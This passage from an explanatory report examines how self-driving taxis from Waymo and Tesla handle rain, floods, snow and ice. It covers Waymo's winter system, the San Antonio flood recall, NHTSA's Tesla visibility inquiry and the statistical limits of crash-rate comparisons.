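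Nvidia's researchers also show how explanations in existing datasets go wrong. One example justifies keeping the current speed on a wet road as a way "to avoid slipping or losing traction". A model trained on many such examples could learn to mention slippery roads without slowing down for them.

Even a good explanation may have no effect on the driving. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Nvidia's model that plans the path has access to the processed images and motion history as well as the explanation. It could plan from the images and motion history without using the explanation. Reinforcement learning increased the agreement between explanations and actions by 37 per cent on Nvidia's measure, but agreement alone does not prove that the explanations influence the actions.

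An experimenter could test whether a driving model uses temperature by showing it the same video of a shaded bridge twice, with −1 °C in the text input the first time and 15 °C the second. A model that used the temperature would plan a lower speed at −1 °C.

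## Self-driving cars in service in rain, snow and ice

Driverless taxi companies started in places such as Phoenix, where roads rarely freeze, and have only recently moved into cities with hard winters. Waymo opened its Denver service to selected members of the public on 1 September 2026, so its first winter with passengers there has only just begun. Most evidence of how its cars handle bad weather still comes from milder cities, where the problem is usually water.

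### Where the cars meet winter

*Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars cover 60 square miles of the city. The cars, a model called the Ojai, have lidar, radar and 13 cameras, with improved cleaning equipment to help them operate in snow. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes almost a year of testing before the launch, sometimes with an employee in the driver's seat and sometimes with nobody in the car, so the tests included one Denver winter.

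WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's cars have joined Waymo's on the streets of Detroit. Waymo also plans to enter Toronto, and AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes its preparations in Germany.

| Place | Company | Outward-looking sensors | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Waymo | Cameras, radar, lidar | Driverless rides for selected customers |
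| Detroit | Waymo | Cameras, radar, lidar | Cars on the streets |
| Detroit | Tesla | Cameras | Cars on the streets |
| Toronto | Waymo | Cameras, radar, lidar | Planned |
| Germany | Waymo | Cameras, radar, lidar | Mapping and tests with drivers |

In Detroit, a camera-only fleet and a fleet with lidar could be compared on the same streets in the same snow, which the dispute over lidar has lacked. The comparison would do little to settle the dispute unless both companies published how far their cars had driven on each kind of surface and whether anyone was supervising them.

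*Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) cites experts who warn that snow can make objects hard to detect and that sensors sometimes work poorly in it. They think Waymo can solve these problems with time and more training data. But most of the new data will come from warmer places. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists the areas where the company expanded in October: Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these, only Nashville often has freezing nights in winter.

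### Waymo's description of its winter system

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) gives the company's own account of how its cars handle snow and ice. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. It also draws conclusions from how other road users behave, much as a driver might suspect ice after seeing the car ahead twitch. Each car gathers weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the same city, so what one car detects could warn others before they reach the same road.

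Waymo's account contains no measurements of how well any of this works, including how often the software mistakes ice for water, how far ahead it can tell them apart, or how much the car slows down. The word "ice" covers both white ice, which is easy to see, and black ice, which is hard to see. Even if the software labeled the ice correctly, the grip would remain uncertain.

The value of sharing grip measurements depends on how many cars there are. Suppose Denver's 60 square miles contain 1,200 miles of street, and 50 cars each average 10 miles an hour, including stops. Together they cover 500 miles an hour, so one passes along a typical street about every two and a half hours. If only one passing car in 20 brakes or turns hard enough to measure the grip, a typical street gets a measurement every two days. Busy roads would get more, and a car that recognised ice by sight could report it without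 braking. A small fleet would still often miss ice that formed overnight and melted by mid-morning.

The company trained and tested the system in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, as well as in simulation. It also used closed tracks to teach the software to respond to a loss of traction on ice. On a closed track, engineers can measure friction directly and then check whether the simulated ice behaves the same way.

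Waymo promises "clear guidelines" about when its cars will operate in local conditions, but it does not specify in its account how much snow or ice would stop the service.

### Driving into water

The clearest documented failure of these cars in bad weather happened on 20 April 2026 in San Antonio, Texas, when an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, calls the section "untraversable".

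Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software, according to NHTSA's recall letter (2026), may slow the car and then let it drive into standing water. The fault mainly concerned roads with higher speed limits. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* puts the estimated share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent, as one would expect when every car runs much the same software. Unlike a person's mistake in driving into a flood, one Waymo's mistake revealed a weakness in the whole fleet, and one good correction could remove it from every car.

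The software could slow the car before the water, so it had apparently detected something unusual, but it failed to determine that the car had to stop. Extra sensors help only partly with that judgement, because a flat sheet of water hides its depth, much as a film of ice hides how little grip there is. People are often bad at judging this too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has said that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water.

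The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent software fix. This first remedy relied on anticipation. In terms of Bayes' rule, Waymo raised the prior for deep water in certain weather and avoided situations in which its cars' perception might be wrong.

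Flooding caused trouble again after those measures, when a storm hit the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the suspension that followed to heavy rain and local flooding. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), from the local site Focal News, adds that the company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its service before stopping it. Photographs showed one stalled car blocking Oak Street.

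A car that stops short of deep water avoids the more dangerous mistake of driving in, but it can still delay an ambulance. Many human drivers would have turned round and found another street. Crash statistics cover neither the stop nor the delay, so they leave out much of what went wrong that morning. They also leave out earlier power cuts, mentioned by Focal News, that put out the traffic lights and left Waymo's cars stuck at junctions.

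The company acted sooner for the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

California had also banned Waymo's cars from freeways earlier that month, a year after the company began carrying customers on them. The state did so because three cars had entered an active construction zone and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade, not because of weather.

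### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software behaves when camera visibility is poor. The investigation covers the version used by private owners, which a driver must supervise, rather than Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

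NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and names six more recent incidents to examine. When Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

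People rely less on sight when they can't see well, but software that doesn't detect that its camera images have degraded keeps relying on them as much as on clear ones. If the software does detect the problem, a car with radar can rely more on the radar, while a car with only cameras has to slow down or hand control to the driver early enough for the driver to react.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, by the company's own analysis. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when the update had reached cars or which cars had it. Tesla had also said in 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" prevents glare from degrading the cameras' view.

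NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in July, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. In one, it asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it gives little indication of the evidence inside. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes an inquiry or seeks a recall, and by early December the agency had announced neither.

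Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA's summary does not give the distance the cars drove in glare, fog or dust. Gaps in Tesla's data may also have hidden other crashes. Low sun blinds people too, so a fair comparison would need the crash rate of unassisted drivers in the same conditions. The findings are a good reason to doubt that Tesla's software always detected when its cameras had a poor view, but they are not evidence about how it drives on ice, because the inquiry concerns visibility and not grip.

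### Crash rates and the missing winter miles

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to the end of January that year. They compared the cars' crashes with human crash rates for the same types of road and vehicle in the same places.

Waymo's cars differed most from human drivers in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Their rate was 96 per cent lower for collisions with a reported injury (95 per cent interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent lower for those in which an airbag inflated (76 to 98). The cars also had significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries, and no type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

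Waymo's researchers have an interest in the result, but that does not explain differences this large, because the company must report its crashes to NHTSA. However, the cars drove these miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which have hardly any ice. The result for single-vehicle crashes would otherwise be the most relevant to ice, since a car that slides off a bend often hits only a tree or a barrier.

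Waymo's account of its winter system reports "tens of thousands" of miles in snow and more than 100 million driverless miles. Even 99,000 snowy miles would be less than 0.1 per cent of that total, and employees may have been at the wheel for some of them. The account gives no separate mileage for ice or gravel, and gravel is probably very rare on the city streets where the service runs.

A small number of miles in snow cannot support a firm conclusion about a fleet's safety. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions, and a fleet drives 50,000 miles in snow without one. At the human rate, that distance would produce 0.2 crashes on average, so a clean record is unsurprising. When no crashes occur, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for the crash rate is roughly three divided by the distance driven. Here that is 60 crashes per million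 miles, fifteen times the assumed human rate.

Tesla's driverless record is too short for the same reason. Its fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by August 2026. At four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1.5 crashes on average over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe would have none about 22 per cent of the time.

A useful comparison on ice might need relatively few miles, because people crash there so often. If ice raised the human crash rate twentyfold, the upper end of the Finnish estimate, the rate would be 80 crashes per million miles, and a fleet could show that it was safer by driving 37,500 icy miles without an injury crash. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in eight days. Waymo's cars in Denver might provide this evidence within a winter or two if they drove on the icy days, the company recorded the road's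 condition on each trip, and someone worked out the human crash rate for the same streets and hours.

An older study shows how hard such comparisons are without mileage. In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems to 35,113 accidents involving ordinary human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to have an accident in most comparable situations, but their chance of an accident was 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

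These figures came from comparing the circumstances of accidents, without data on how far each group had driven in rain, at dusk or in any other condition. If test fleets did a larger share of their driving at dusk than other drivers did, a larger share of their accidents would happen then, even if the cars drove just as well at dusk. The data also came from earlier vehicles, many of them test cars with a person at the wheel, so the study does not establish how today's driverless taxis perform in rain or at dusk.

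### What a parked fleet does to the figures

A taxi company can keep its self-driving cars off the road in a storm, while crash figures for human drivers include people who drove through it. This makes the company's record look better by comparison, and the size of the effect depends on the climate.

Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles on clear roads and 40 on icy ones, and a self-driving fleet matches their rate on clear roads but stays parked whenever there is ice.

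| | Warm city | Snowy city |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human driving on ice | 0.1% | 5% |
| Human crashes per million miles, all weather | 4.04 | 5.8 |
| Fleet's crashes per million miles, clear roads only | 4 | 4 |
| Apparent advantage of the fleet | 1% | 31% |

Avoiding ice in a warm city could produce nowhere near the differences of more than 90 per cent that Kusano and colleagues found at junctions, even if avoiding heavy rain added a little to the effect. In a snowy city, though, a fleet that was no safer than human drivers could appear almost a third safer because it never drove on ice. Researchers could remove this advantage by excluding human drivers' crashes during the hours when the fleet was parked.

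Pausing a driverless taxi service during a storm does not necessarily prevent crashes. Someone who can't get a ride may stay home, take a bus, or drive their own car. The fleet's safety record improves in every case, but the number of crashes in the city falls only if enough people stay home or take the bus. Those who drive themselves could be in more danger if the driverless car would have handled the storm better than they do.

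Crash comparisons can also overstate a fleet's skill, because human crash figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, who crash more in any weather. A fleet could beat the human average on icy roads while judging ice worse than a sober driver with years of winter experience. Companies deciding whether to run a service may care most about the average, but anyone asking whether machines can match human anticipation would also want to compare them with good drivers.

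### Deciding not to drive

Cancelling a trip is the earliest way to respond to an anticipated hazard. On very slippery roads, it reduces the danger far more than a small change in speed.

People seldom stay off the road in bad weather. In Sihvola's Finnish study, traffic was only about 10 per cent lighter in poor or hazardous conditions. Many drivers, such as nurses going to work or lorry drivers making deliveries, probably had little choice. Others may have felt safe because earlier trips had gone well. A self-driving taxi company loses fares when it pauses service, but it can stop hundreds of cars with one decision, and its lawyers and regulators can remind it of the risk.

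At the end of November, Waymo anticipated danger better than a driver who set out and hoped for the best. But much of that foresight apparently came from staff who followed the forecasts, so the decision does not show that the cars' software can foresee a hazard. A cautious company can run a safe service even if its software is poor at judging slippery roads, and passengers may mind only on the days when they can't get a ride.

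This approach suits storms and floods better than black ice. Forecasters can predict a major storm days ahead, and the whole city can see it arrive. Black ice may form on a few bridges after a clear night while the surrounding streets stay dry. In Denver, most winter nights fall below freezing, so a company that stopped service whenever a bridge might freeze would go months with little service before mid-morning.

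A more precise option is to avoid particular roads. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo changed its maps as well as its weather limits. It could do the same for ice by marking shaded bridges on the map and sending cars another way when the temperature, recent rain and time of night made ice likely. The detour might take five minutes. Human drivers can do this too, if they know the bridge and remember the rain, but few would take a detour every cold morning to avoid ice that is usually not there. Software could do it every time, even if the bridge had been safe the day before.
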